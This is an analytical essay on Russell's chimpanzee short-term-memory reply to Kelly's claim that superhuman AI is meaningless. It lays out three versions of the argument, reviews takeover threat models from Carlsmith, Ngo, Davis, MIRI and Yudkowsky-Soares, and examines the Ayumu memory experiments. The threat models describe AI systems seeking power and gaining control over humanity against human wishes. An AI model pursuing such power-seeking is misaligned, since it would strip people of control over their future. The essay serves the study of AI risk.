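# Must an AI surpass humans at everything to be dangerous? The argument from chimpanzee short-term memory

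## The objection that intelligence has many dimensions, and the chimpanzee reply

"Superintelligence" means, roughly, an intellect far beyond the human one, though writers disagree about whether it must be far beyond humans at everything. A common reason for not worrying about superintelligent AI is that the idea seems confused. Some critics argue that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in 2019 that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has not protected them from humans. If he is right, we cannot conclude that an AI is harmless just because it is worse than people at something.

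### Kelly's essay

Russell was answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In April 2017 the technology publication Backchannel ran Kelly's essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", also titled *The AI Cargo Cult*. Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions behind the prediction of an AI takeover and answers them with five "heresies". The first is that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." The other four concern whether any mind is general-purpose, what it would cost to copy human thinking in another medium, whether intelligence has an upper limit, and how much progress comes from thinking rather than experiment.

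Kelly objects to a picture he finds in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in detail for taking the risk seriously. The picture places intelligence on a single line, with a small animal near the bottom and a genius near the top, as if it were loudness in decibels. Anyone who accepts the line can easily imagine intelligence rising far past the human level. Kelly compares it to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans on the top rung. Biologists reject that ladder, he says, because bacteria and cockroaches have the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind them as humans do. As a test, he proposes trying to rank eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the order, though zoologists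 have many measurements of different kinds of cognition.

Kelly describes intelligence as a mixture of many abilities rather than a single quantity. He names seven kinds of thinking that go into a human mind (deduction, induction, symbolic reasoning, emotional intelligence, spatial logic, short-term memory and long-term memory) and says that the mixture varies between individuals and between species. A squirrel, he says, remembers the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, though he gives no source for the figure. The squirrel's other abilities are weak compared with a person's, and Kelly thinks machines are similarly uneven. A calculator excels at arithmetic, and Google's memory is in one respect already beyond any human's, but nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, because people can do so many things that it can't. He expects future machines to exceed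 people in many dimensions, and yet "no one entity will do all we do better". Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outrun, outlift and outcut the human body, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of minds partly because of an engineer's rule of thumb that design always involves tradeoffs, so nobody can optimize every dimension at once.

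A *cognitive dimension* is a kind of mental ability that can be measured separately from others, such as navigation or arithmetic. An *ability profile* lists an agent's level on each cognitive dimension under consideration. A taxi driver who knows every street in the city but forgets passengers' names has an uneven profile. In these terms, Kelly's view is that every mind has an uneven profile and that nobody can reduce a profile to one number.

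Up to this point there is less disagreement than Kelly's tone suggests. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that *Superintelligence* allows that many machines and animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains. It also notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes narrow AI as working "at human levels or better" at its particular function, but still places it below humans on his scale because humans can do a much wider range of things. So the people who put intelligence on a single line would already have known about cases like the calculator and the squirrel. They, unlike Kelly, don't go from "many dimensions" to "meaningless".

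It is also unclear whether Kelly himself holds the strong version. At the end of the essay he says that he could be wrong, that someone might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that superhuman AI is a remote threat with a probability greater than zero. He agrees with the people who worry about it that engineers should try to build friendly AIs. But a meaningless phrase can't describe something that has a small probability of happening, so he seems closer to believing that the phrase is very unlikely to be true of any one machine. In later posts on his blog, The Technium, he keeps the claim that intelligence has many dimensions but writes less about whether the phrase has a meaning. He compares intelligence to a chemical compound whose elements nobody has identified, and of which there may be dozens or hundreds.

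### A first answer: better at everything

One early response, a post titled *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but argues that comparisons can still make sense. It gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and several other skills. Every major-league center fielder is still vastly better at the position than the blogger, because every one of them is better at each of these skills.

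The relation in this example is called *dominance*. Suppose one agent's abilities are (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) and another's are (b₁, b₂, …, bₙ), with one number for each cognitive dimension. The first agent dominates the second if aᵢ is at least as large as bᵢ for every i, and strictly larger for at least one. This definition doesn't require weighing one ability against another, so it doesn't need the universal metric that Kelly says is missing.

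Dominance leaves most pairs of agents unranked, though, because the otherwise weaker agent needs to be ahead on only one dimension to break the ranking. Suppose there were only Kelly's seven kinds of thinking, and a coin toss decided which of two agents was better at each. One agent would dominate the other only if all seven coins fell the same way, and the chance of that is 2 in 128, or about 1.6 percent. With twenty dimensions, it is about 1 in 500,000. These figures exaggerate how rare dominance is, because real abilities are not independent coin tosses (people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others), but they show how demanding the standard is.

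The Princeton post more or less accepts this. It predicts a long period in which machines are better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others, with machines surpassing people in more and more dimensions but no single moment when they overtake us. A reader commenting under the post notes that the component skills of playing center field are well known, but doubts that anyone understands the components of intelligence as well. Kelly's remark about unidentified elements supports this doubt. Without an agreed list of dimensions, nobody could check whether a machine had surpassed people on all of them.

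The objection would be reassuring if a machine had to surpass humans at everything to be dangerous, because a machine with even one lasting weakness would then be safe.

### Russell's reply

In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) discusses reasons people have given for dismissing the risk from AI, and he takes up Kelly's objection under the heading "It's complicated". He starts by conceding most of the premise. He agrees that a single IQ number can't capture the whole of human intelligence. Alice may have more spatial intelligence than Bob but less social intelligence, so people can't be strictly ranked. This is even more true of machines. Google's search engine and AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, have so little in common that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. Russell calls the notion of "machine IQ" problematic and thinks it misleading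 to describe the future as a one-dimensional IQ race between humans and machines. In chapter 5, he also doubts that machine intelligence will ever be strictly measurable on a linear scale.

Russell first mentions that a machine could exceed human capabilities in all relevant dimensions, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standards. He calls this a "rather strong assumption" and puts it aside because he thinks he can refute Kelly without it.

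Chimpanzees, he writes, "probably have better short-term memory than humans", even on tasks designed around human skills, such as recalling sequences of digits. Short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence, so humans are not ahead of chimpanzees on every dimension, however far ahead they are on others. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is also a meaningless concept.

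Russell ends by considering the chimpanzees' situation. He calls the conclusion "cold comfort" to them and to the other apes, the whales and the dolphins, all of which he thinks survive "only because we deign to allow it". It is even less comfort to the species that humans have already driven to extinction. He adds that it should also be cold comfort to anyone who worries about being wiped out by machines.

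In October 2019, the magazine IEEE Spectrum printed an adaptation of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which makes the same argument but shortens the list of animals to "the chimpanzees and other species". The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) quotes the magazine's wording rather than the book's. His quotation begins with Kelly's name and so leaves out the concession about Alice, Bob and AlphaGo. Someone who knows the passage only from the review could easily think that Russell believes in a single scale of intelligence.

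Alexander reads the reply as an objection that Kelly's argument is "proving too much", meaning that if it worked, it would also prove something plainly false. He says that, for all practical purposes, it is meaningful to call humans smarter than chimps. His one complaint is that Russell failed to cite *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody that claims to give seven arguments against machines ever becoming larger than humans. The parody fits this reading because size also has several components, such as height, width and weight, but that doesn't make "bigger than a human" meaningless.

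The "cold comfort" ending can also be read as an argument that doesn't depend on what "smarter" means. Kelly might well accept that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, since he places humans and cockroaches on the same outer ring of the tree of life. Even so, chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans, and their good memory hasn't changed that. This version seems more damaging, because someone who refuses to rank minds still has to explain why a machine would be safe.

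### The memory in the example

Psychologists have two easily confused terms for the kind of ability Russell's example depends on. One is *short-term memory*, the ability to hold a small amount of information for seconds. *Working Memory Predicts Long‐Term Recognition of Auditory Sequences* uses the standard example of remembering a phone number just long enough to write it down. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the information lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. The psychologist George Miller estimated the capacity at seven chunks of information, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to four, give or take one.

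*Working memory* holds information for seconds while a person uses or updates it. A shopper keeping a running total of prices relies on it, because each new item changes the total. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* describes working memory as a mental workspace, broader than a passive store, and criticizes researchers' frequent use of "working memory" and "short-term memory" interchangeably and inconsistently.

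Russell's book says "short-term memory", but its endnote cites a 2007 paper by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa titled "Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees". The choice of term affects how much the example proves. Briefly retaining a set of numerals shows that an animal can store information well, but not whether it can also work with that information. Collins explains in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that even the claim about storage is disputed.

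### What a judge of the argument has to settle

Russell takes several things for granted in his passage, which is less than a page long. Judging whether his argument works, or whether a similar claim about some AI system's weakness is reassuring, requires answering roughly these questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What exactly does the argument conclude, and from which premises? A counterexample to Kelly's inference is a much smaller thing than a positive case that AI is dangerous.
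2. Do chimpanzees really remember digits better than humans do? If they don't, can another animal or another ability take their place in the argument?
3. Why do humans have power over chimpanzees? Russell's comparison assumes that intelligence has a lot to do with it. If the cause lies mostly elsewhere, the comparison tells us less about machines.
4. What should "superintelligent" mean for a system whose ability profile is uneven, given that dominance is such a demanding standard?
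5. Which abilities would an AI need in order to endanger people, and when would one weak ability be enough to stop it? In the same chapter Russell dismisses the calculator on the ground that skill at arithmetic does not equip it to take over the world. So he too thinks that some abilities count for more than others here, and the chimpanzee example doesn't reveal which.
6. How do the profiles of actual AI systems compare with the answer to the fifth question?

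## Setting out the argument: three versions and what each must show

Russell's chimpanzee passage is a few sentences long, but it supports at least three different arguments. These depend on different facts, so a discovery that refutes one may not affect the others. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still have a false premise, so we need to check both whether each version's conclusion follows and whether its premises are true.

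### Version A: reduction to absurdity

Russell tries to reduce to absurdity Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He accepts the claim for the sake of argument, then draws a conclusion from it that its supporters won't want to accept.

1. If having many dimensions makes "smarter than humans" meaningless, it makes "smarter than chimpanzees" meaningless too.
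2. Chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.
3. So if Kelly is right about the phrase, one species can be at the mercy of another even though it is meaningless to call either of them smarter.

This argument is valid, and its conclusion about AI is modest. Even if "smarter than humans" means nothing, that alone doesn't make people safe from machines.

Version A doesn't depend on the memory test, and it would be no weaker if humans turned out to remember digits better than chimpanzees do. Kelly infers "meaningless" from the number of dimensions alone, regardless of who is ahead on each. Russell's passage combines two steps. He needs the chimpanzees' good memory to say that humans are *not* smarter than chimpanzees by Kelly's standard, but not to say that the comparison is meaningless by that standard.

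The argument leaves a lot unproved, including whether any machine will ever have that kind of power over people. It also doesn't show how to compare two minds, only that people can be in trouble even if no one knows how to compare them.

A more direct response is that things can be compared even when they vary along many dimensions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, agrees that intelligence is "highly multi-dimensional", but points out that the quality of a house is too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. He invites anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" to replace it with "cognitive abilities like planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, etc", and the worry remains after the replacement.

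### Version B: a counterexample

The second version targets the *necessity claim*, that one agent can endanger another only if it surpasses the other on every cognitive dimension.

1. According to the necessity claim, humans can endanger chimpanzees only if humans surpass them on every cognitive dimension.
2. Humans do endanger chimpanzees.
3. Humans don't surpass chimpanzees on every cognitive dimension, because chimpanzees have better short-term memory.
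4. So the necessity claim is false.

This is also valid. The necessity claim covers every pair of agents, so a single exception refutes it. In the notation used earlier for ability profiles, the claim is that if the first agent can endanger the second, then aᵢ > bᵢ for every dimension i. An exception is a pair in which the first agent can endanger the second even though aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for some i. The argument therefore works even if chimpanzees only match humans at remembering digits.

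Version B does need a fact about memory, but many other facts could take its place. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, and people can certainly endanger bats. Examples among humans are even easier to find. A mugger who has never learned chess can rob a grandmaster. These examples make the necessity claim look so weak that one might wonder whether anybody believes it.

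Kelly never explicitly states the necessity claim. He says that no single machine will do everything better than people do, and Russell, not Kelly, describes the slogan as wiping away all concerns about superintelligence "in a single stroke". But anyone who argues directly from "this system can't do X" to "this system can't hurt us" is relying on the necessity claim or something close to it. Without it, they would need to show that the weakness at X is connected to the harm.

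A critic can also fall back on a weaker claim, that a machine must surpass people in the abilities that matter for gaining control over them. Version B doesn't refute this claim. Remembering flashed digits may have little to do with controlling another species, and if so, the example of humans and chimpanzees is consistent with the weaker claim.

### Version C: an analogy

The third version is the one that frightens people.

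1. Humans have power over chimpanzees mainly because of their cognitive abilities, even though some of those abilities are no better than a chimpanzee's.
2. Future AI systems may be as far ahead of humans, in the abilities that matter, as humans are ahead of chimpanzees.
3. A lead of that kind would give AI systems power over humans, as it gave humans power over chimpanzees.
4. So AI systems may come to have power over humans.

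The argument isn't valid without the third premise, because two pairs can be alike in one respect and different in another. With that premise the conclusion follows, but the argument then depends mostly on whether the premise is true. Carlsmith calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

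Versions of C differ in how large a lead over humans they assume AIs will have. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that if people create AIs "significantly more intelligent than we are in every cognitive domain", humans may lose power as other animals did before them. Russell puts this strong assumption aside, and Kelly can easily answer it because he denies that anyone will build such a machine. A more careful version of C would assume a lead only in certain abilities, and anyone defending it would have to specify which.

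Version C also reaches a conclusion about power, which does not by itself establish harm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, found four speakers who argued from the gap in intelligence alone. They reasoned that once AI passes the human level, people can't control it and are exposed to abuse, because a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Twelve speakers used a chain that also includes the AI's goals, in which AI systems pursue aims that conflict with human survival and override people in the process. The claim about goals is another premise that could be false, but it explains why a powerful AI would do any damage.

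Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* sets out a fuller form, which he calls the "second species argument". It has four claims:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, the goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident of the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second, in each case assuming the claims before it. His reason bears directly on the chimpanzee comparison, because he attributes human success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. An AI could have the intelligence without the drive. So even if the gap in ability between AI and humans exactly matched the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the comparison would leave out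 the drive that humans had.

Carlsmith uses six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. The first premise requires superiority only at some set of tasks, so Carlsmith does not need the necessity claim, and all six premises are compatible with Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything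 better.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He calls the estimate "highly-unstable". The total can be this low even if no single premise is far-fetched. If each premise had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be about 5 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. We can't work out which of these numbers to use from facts about chimpanzees' memory.

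| Version | Facts it needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reduction to absurdity | Animal minds also have many dimensions; chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans | Even if "smarter than humans" is meaningless, that alone doesn't make people safe |
| B. Counterexample | Humans endanger chimpanzees; chimpanzees at least match humans on one cognitive dimension | An agent can endanger another without surpassing it at everything |
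| C. Analogy | Cognitive abilities explain human power over chimpanzees; AI may gain a similar lead over humans; the lead would have the same effect | AI may come to have power over humans |

### Establishing B and announcing C

Russell says only that Kelly's argument is "cold comfort" to people who worry about being wiped out by machines, which versions A and B support. The easiest mistake to make with his passage is to prove B and then talk as if C had been proved. The mistake is tempting because the passage starts with a narrow point of logic about memory and ends, two sentences later, with extinct species and machines wiping people out. A reader who has just pictured humans deciding the fate of chimpanzees will probably remember that picture along with the logic.

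Versions A and B remove one reason for confidence that AI is safe. Anyone who had no other reason should become less confident, but how much less depends on facts about AI that neither version includes. Suppose a homeowner thinks her house is safe because a burglar would need a key to every door. One burglary through a kitchen window, anywhere in the world, is enough to show that burglars don't need the keys, but not how likely she is to be burgled tonight.

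Russell's summary at the end of the magazine article has the same limit. He writes that the skeptics "have failed to explain why superintelligent AI systems will necessarily remain under human control". If that is true, nobody has shown that the risk is negligible, but showing that it is large would still take a separate argument. Russell offers one elsewhere in the article, based on machines that pursue badly specified objectives, and it does not involve chimpanzees.

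### The same objection applied to size

The April Fools' paper *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* is the best-known attempt to ridicule the kind of argument Kelly makes, though it can't have been a reply to his essay, which appeared 24 days later. In the second argument, on the "meaninglessness of 'human-level largeness'", Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether a machine reaches human size when it has the height of an average person, or the volume, or the weight, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". They argue that there are infinitely many such measures and that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others, so predictions of larger-than-human machines are "not even wrong". In a footnote, they grant that some systems already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions" and give lamp posts as the example.

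This is a fair attack on the slogan. The argument about size has the same form (there are many measures, so the comparison means nothing), and its conclusion is false because a cargo ship is larger than a person. The form is therefore invalid, and anyone who wants to keep Kelly's conclusion has to point to a difference between intelligence and size.

Size and intelligence differ, though. The ordinary measures of size tend to rise together. Doubling every length of an object increases its surface area fourfold and its volume eightfold. A cargo ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so it dominates people in size. Kelly doubts that anything will dominate people in intelligence, and the joke gives him no reason to reconsider, because the size of ships isn't evidence about intelligence. We also know how to measure height and weight, while he thinks that most of the components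 of intelligence are still unidentified.

Size comparisons can also be unclear. A ship is clearly larger than a person, but a garden hose is longer and much lighter, so it makes little sense to insist that it must be either larger or smaller. "Smarter than" may be similar, clear when one side is far ahead on nearly everything and unclear when each side has big advantages. If future AI systems are far ahead of us on nearly everything, the parody is a good guide to them. If each side has big advantages, Kelly is right that the phrase won't help much, but he would still need another reason to think the systems harmless.

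The parody is less fair to the rest of Kelly's essay. It offers a mock proof that supersized machines are impossible, and a footnote adds that the people who worry about them often accept that such machines are unlikely to arrive soon. Kelly ends by calling superhuman AI highly unlikely rather than impossible, and one could say the same of very large machines without being ridiculous.

A person can dismiss the many-dimensions objection and still find the main argument on the other side weak, as Ben Garfinkel, the paper's first author, did. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk given a year after the parody, he said that the published arguments for catastrophic AI accidents often rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as general intelligence and weren't decisive. Two years later, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he jokingly listed "the obvious impossibility of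 building machines that are larger than humans" among his research topics. In the same post he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety as a high priority.

### What survives of Kelly's essay

Kelly's best defence is to drop the slogan and keep his forecast of "many hundreds of extra-human new species of thinking", most of them unlike human minds and none of them general-purpose. Progress in AI would then resemble the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animals appeared, rather than a nuclear explosion. He prefers "extra-human" to "superhuman" because these minds would be outside our experience but not necessarily superior to ours.

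None of this depends on whether "smarter than humans" has a meaning. Version A concerns what follows if the phrase is meaningless, and version B concerns what an agent needs to be dangerous. Neither predicts what engineers will build. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, makes a similar forecast with more care. In their view, systems that mix superhuman strengths with serious weaknesses are much more likely than a system that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. They also warn skeptics against treating one bizarre failure as evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, since humans fall for optical illusions and nobody treats that as evidence against human intelligence.

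Kelly's main support for his forecast is that a "do everything" machine can't do each thing as well as a machine specialized for it. That is plausible, but it supports the forecast only weakly, because it compares machines with other machines rather than with people. A good decathlete loses to specialists in all ten events and still beats the average person in each. A general-purpose AI could likewise be worse than some specialized program at every task and still better than people at every task. Kelly's tradeoff would rule this out only if humans were already close to the limit on some dimensions. He asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?" but gives no evidence that we are.

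Even if Kelly is right that there will be many specialized minds, it doesn't follow that they will pose no danger. To show that, he would need either the necessity claim, which version B refutes, or an argument that specialized minds lack whatever it takes to threaten people. He begins to make the second argument in the last part of the essay, where he says that thinking alone doesn't produce results, because experiments take time, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. This is an objection to version C, and it is much better than the slogan.

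### Davis's critique of *Superintelligence*

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had objected to the single scale two and a half years before Kelly, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He says that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value, writes differential equations for its growth, and would probably defend this as a simplification. But Davis thinks some of Bostrom's conclusions depend on the simplification, especially the prediction that AI will go quickly from human level to far beyond it. Unlike Kelly, he doesn't say that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

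Davis accepts that some quantities connected with intelligence are measurable, such as processing speed and memory size, but says nobody knows how they relate to intelligence itself. He is unimpressed by speed because if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can for someone willing to wait ten times as long.

Davis's second objection is to the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous increase in power. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to people as people relate to mice. "What if," Davis asks, "it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse, but the survival of mice has never depended on the goodwill of elephants.

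Versions A and B don't answer this objection. Davis can agree that "smarter than" has a meaning and that a dangerous machine may have weaknesses, because he doubts a different claim, the third premise of version C, that a big lead in ability brings power. He still calls a general AI "potentially dangerous", wants machines to have an off switch they can't block, and doesn't object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence.

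The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, answered Davis in February 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* observes that Bostrom calls his equations illustrative and says he could instead have represented an ability profile as a surface in many-dimensional space. It also quotes a version of the argument for rapid progress in which the philosopher David Chalmers never mentions intelligence. Chalmers argues that people may build systems that are better at programming than people are, that those systems may build still better programmers, and that if programming ability goes along with various reasoning abilities, those abilities will rise rapidly too.

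This removes the single scale but assumes that the abilities rise together. MIRI recognizes the problem and lists it as an open question whether other abilities might "lag far behind" the one that improves itself. Someone with Kelly's view of the mind would expect them to. So the number of dimensions still matters to how fast and how evenly AI improves, even though it doesn't make the comparison with humans meaningless.

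In reply to Davis's elephant comparison, MIRI argues that machines could have much larger advantages over humans than elephants have over mice. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Saving time, which Davis dismisses, would then be a huge practical advantage. MIRI concedes that such scientists could be held up waiting for someone to build a particle accelerator. It adds that the routes to superintelligence have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains, so there is no special reason to expect the gap between AI and humans to resemble the gap between elephants and mice.

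That last point seems right, but humans and chimpanzees are mammals too. If differences between mammals tell us little about AI, we can't dismiss the elephant example and still rely on the chimpanzee one. MIRI would then have to rest its case on the speed of the hardware and what a fast thinker could do with it, and version C would add little.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its website has a page titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, where a scalar is something a single number can describe. The page answers "No" and cites Davis's paper as an example of the critique it responds to. It concedes to Davis that more computing hardware may not always produce smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power,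 and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But it argues that such limits won't happen to stop AI close to the human range, because biological brains have limitations that machines lack.

According to the page, animal intelligence is not a scalar either, yet there is "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees". AI systems could have limits and complications of their own and still open up a similar gap over humans.

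This version doesn't mention short-term memory, so it doesn't depend on a disputed experiment. But without some ability at which chimpanzees at least equal humans, the comparison between the two species no longer refutes the necessity claim. A critic could say that humans overpowered chimpanzees because they were better at everything, and that an AI would have to be better than humans at everything too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence could have limitations, but their account of the human case doesn't include a limitation that chimpanzees lack.

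This leaves a reply to the slogan and a short form of version C. The reply to the slogan works for the same reason that Carlsmith's mansion does. The argument is weaker as an answer to Davis, who asked why a gap in intelligence should bring power and gave elephants and mice as a pair in which it didn't. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers him with the one pair of species in which it did.

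## Checking the evidence: do chimpanzees remember digits better than humans?

Of the three versions of Russell's argument, only version B needs chimpanzees to be at least as good as people at some kind of remembering. His evidence comes from the Primate Research Institute of Kyoto University, where a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat nine university students at a memory test on a touch screen. Nobody disputes that result, but Ayumu had practised for a long time beforehand and the students, according to critics, hadn't practised at all. When other researchers let people practise, the people caught up with him. The evidence therefore supports a much weaker claim than Russell's sentence suggests, though probably one strong enough for his argument.

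### The Kyoto experiments

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa worked with six chimpanzees, three mothers and a child of each. Ayumu's mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn to label sets of real objects with Arabic numerals. The other five had taken part in many experiments, but none with numerals. In 2004, when the young chimpanzees turned four, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. The numerals moved to new positions on every trial, so a chimpanzee couldn't succeed by learning a fixed path. All the beginners learned the order and could then handle sets with gaps, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, without further teaching.

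Memory came into it about a year later, with the *masking task*. As soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered all the others, and the animal had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. All six mastered this. Guessing is little help, because n numerals can be touched in n! different orders. Inoue and Matsuzawa give the chance of a lucky success as 1 in 24 with four numerals, 1 in 120 with five and 1 in 362,880 with nine. (These figures treat the first touch as a guess too. In the masking task the lowest numeral is still visible at that point, so an animal that knew the order but remembered nothing would succeed once in 24 trials with five numerals.)

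The three young chimpanzees generally did better than the three mothers, and Ayumu did best. A dozen people also tried the masking task with nine numerals. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that the young chimpanzees were faster than the people but no more accurate. Players can study the screen for as long as they like before the first touch, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of who has the better memory.

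In the *limited-hold task*, the player no longer controls how long the numerals stay visible. The player touches a white circle, five numerals appear, and white squares then cover all of them. Inoue and Matsuzawa showed the numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The longest time is about how long players had waited before their first touch in the masking task with five numerals. The shortest is about as long as a single eye movement takes, so players can't look around the screen. Only Ayumu, Ai and nine university students took part in this comparison. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student did one session.

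At a display time of 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 percent of trials correct. At 210 milliseconds, the students' average fell to about 38 percent, while Ayumu stayed at about 79 percent. (Science News' *Chimp Champ* rounds these to 40 and "nearly 80".) Ai scored below the students' average and, like them, got worse as the display time shortened. Ayumu's scores showed no statistically significant change across the three display times (p = 0.136), and his lead over the students was significant at 430 and 210 milliseconds (p < 0.001 for each).

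Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an "extraordinary working memory capability" for numerals, better than that of human adults. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one animal, Ayumu. The other two young chimpanzees did the masking task but not this comparison, and the only other chimpanzee in it did worse than the people. The p-value below 0.001 means that Ayumu reliably outscored these nine students, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees in general outscore people. Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown* also warns against generalizing from Ayumu.

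The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A trial counts as correct only if every touch is right, so someone who remembers most of the numerals can get the same zero as someone who remembers none. Suppose a player remembers where the lowest k of the five numerals were and guesses the order of the rest. The chance of a correct trial is then 1/(5 − k)!, which is 1 in 6 if k is two, 1 in 2 if k is three, and certainty if k is four. If a player's memory varies by no more than one numeral from trial to trial, a score of 38 percent requires remembering an average of about 2.6 numerals, and 79 percent requires about 3.6. So although Ayumu's score was double the students', he may have remembered only about one more numeral than they did.

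### What happened when people practised

By the time of the comparison, Ayumu had been touching numerals in order since he was four and finding covered ones since he was about five. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, argued that his greater practice could explain the result. They gave two people practice at the Kyoto task, and both reached Ayumu's level of accuracy.

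Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, went further by training two university students for 300 blocks of 50 trials. Afterwards the students "substantially outperformed the chimpanzee". One student, J.S., got 96.5 percent of trials right with an added delay. Cook and Wilson found no difference between that score and J.S.'s final test without the delay, so J.S. was well above Ayumu's 79 percent. They concluded that there was no evidence of a superior kind of memory in young chimpanzees.

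Accounts of these experiments differ on how much practice the human participants had. Plus Magazine's *Aping around numbers* says that the nine Kyoto students trained for six months. Inoue and Matsuzawa mention only one test session per student, and both sets of critics say that the students had no practice, so the magazine is probably wrong. Accounts also differ on the people Silberberg and Kearns trained. In a letter to *Science*, which Collins quotes, Cook and Wilson cite that experiment as evidence that people can match Ayumu after "very moderate practice". Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, call the same training "extensive".

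Cook and Wilson's own students did 15,000 training trials, which is more than a moderate amount but not out of proportion to what the Kyoto chimpanzees do. In a later experiment at the same institute, a session of 50 trials took three to five minutes, and the animals did four to six sessions a day on average. At that pace, 15,000 trials, or 300 sessions, would take 50 to 75 days.

Ayumu's score was steady across the three display times from his first limited-hold session, but this doesn't answer Cook and Wilson's objection about practice, because he had already spent a long time finding covered numerals in the masking task. A better defence of the original claim is that nobody can make the practice equal. The students had used digits since early childhood, and no chimpanzee can attempt the task without months of teaching. To find out which species has the greater natural talent for this,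 we would need to measure how quickly each improves from a comparable start, and none of these experiments did that.

Each retest also had only two participants, too few to show how well the average person would do after the same training. But Inoue and Matsuzawa claim that young chimpanzees have an ability beyond that of human adults, and a few ordinary adults who reach the same level with practice are enough to make that doubtful.

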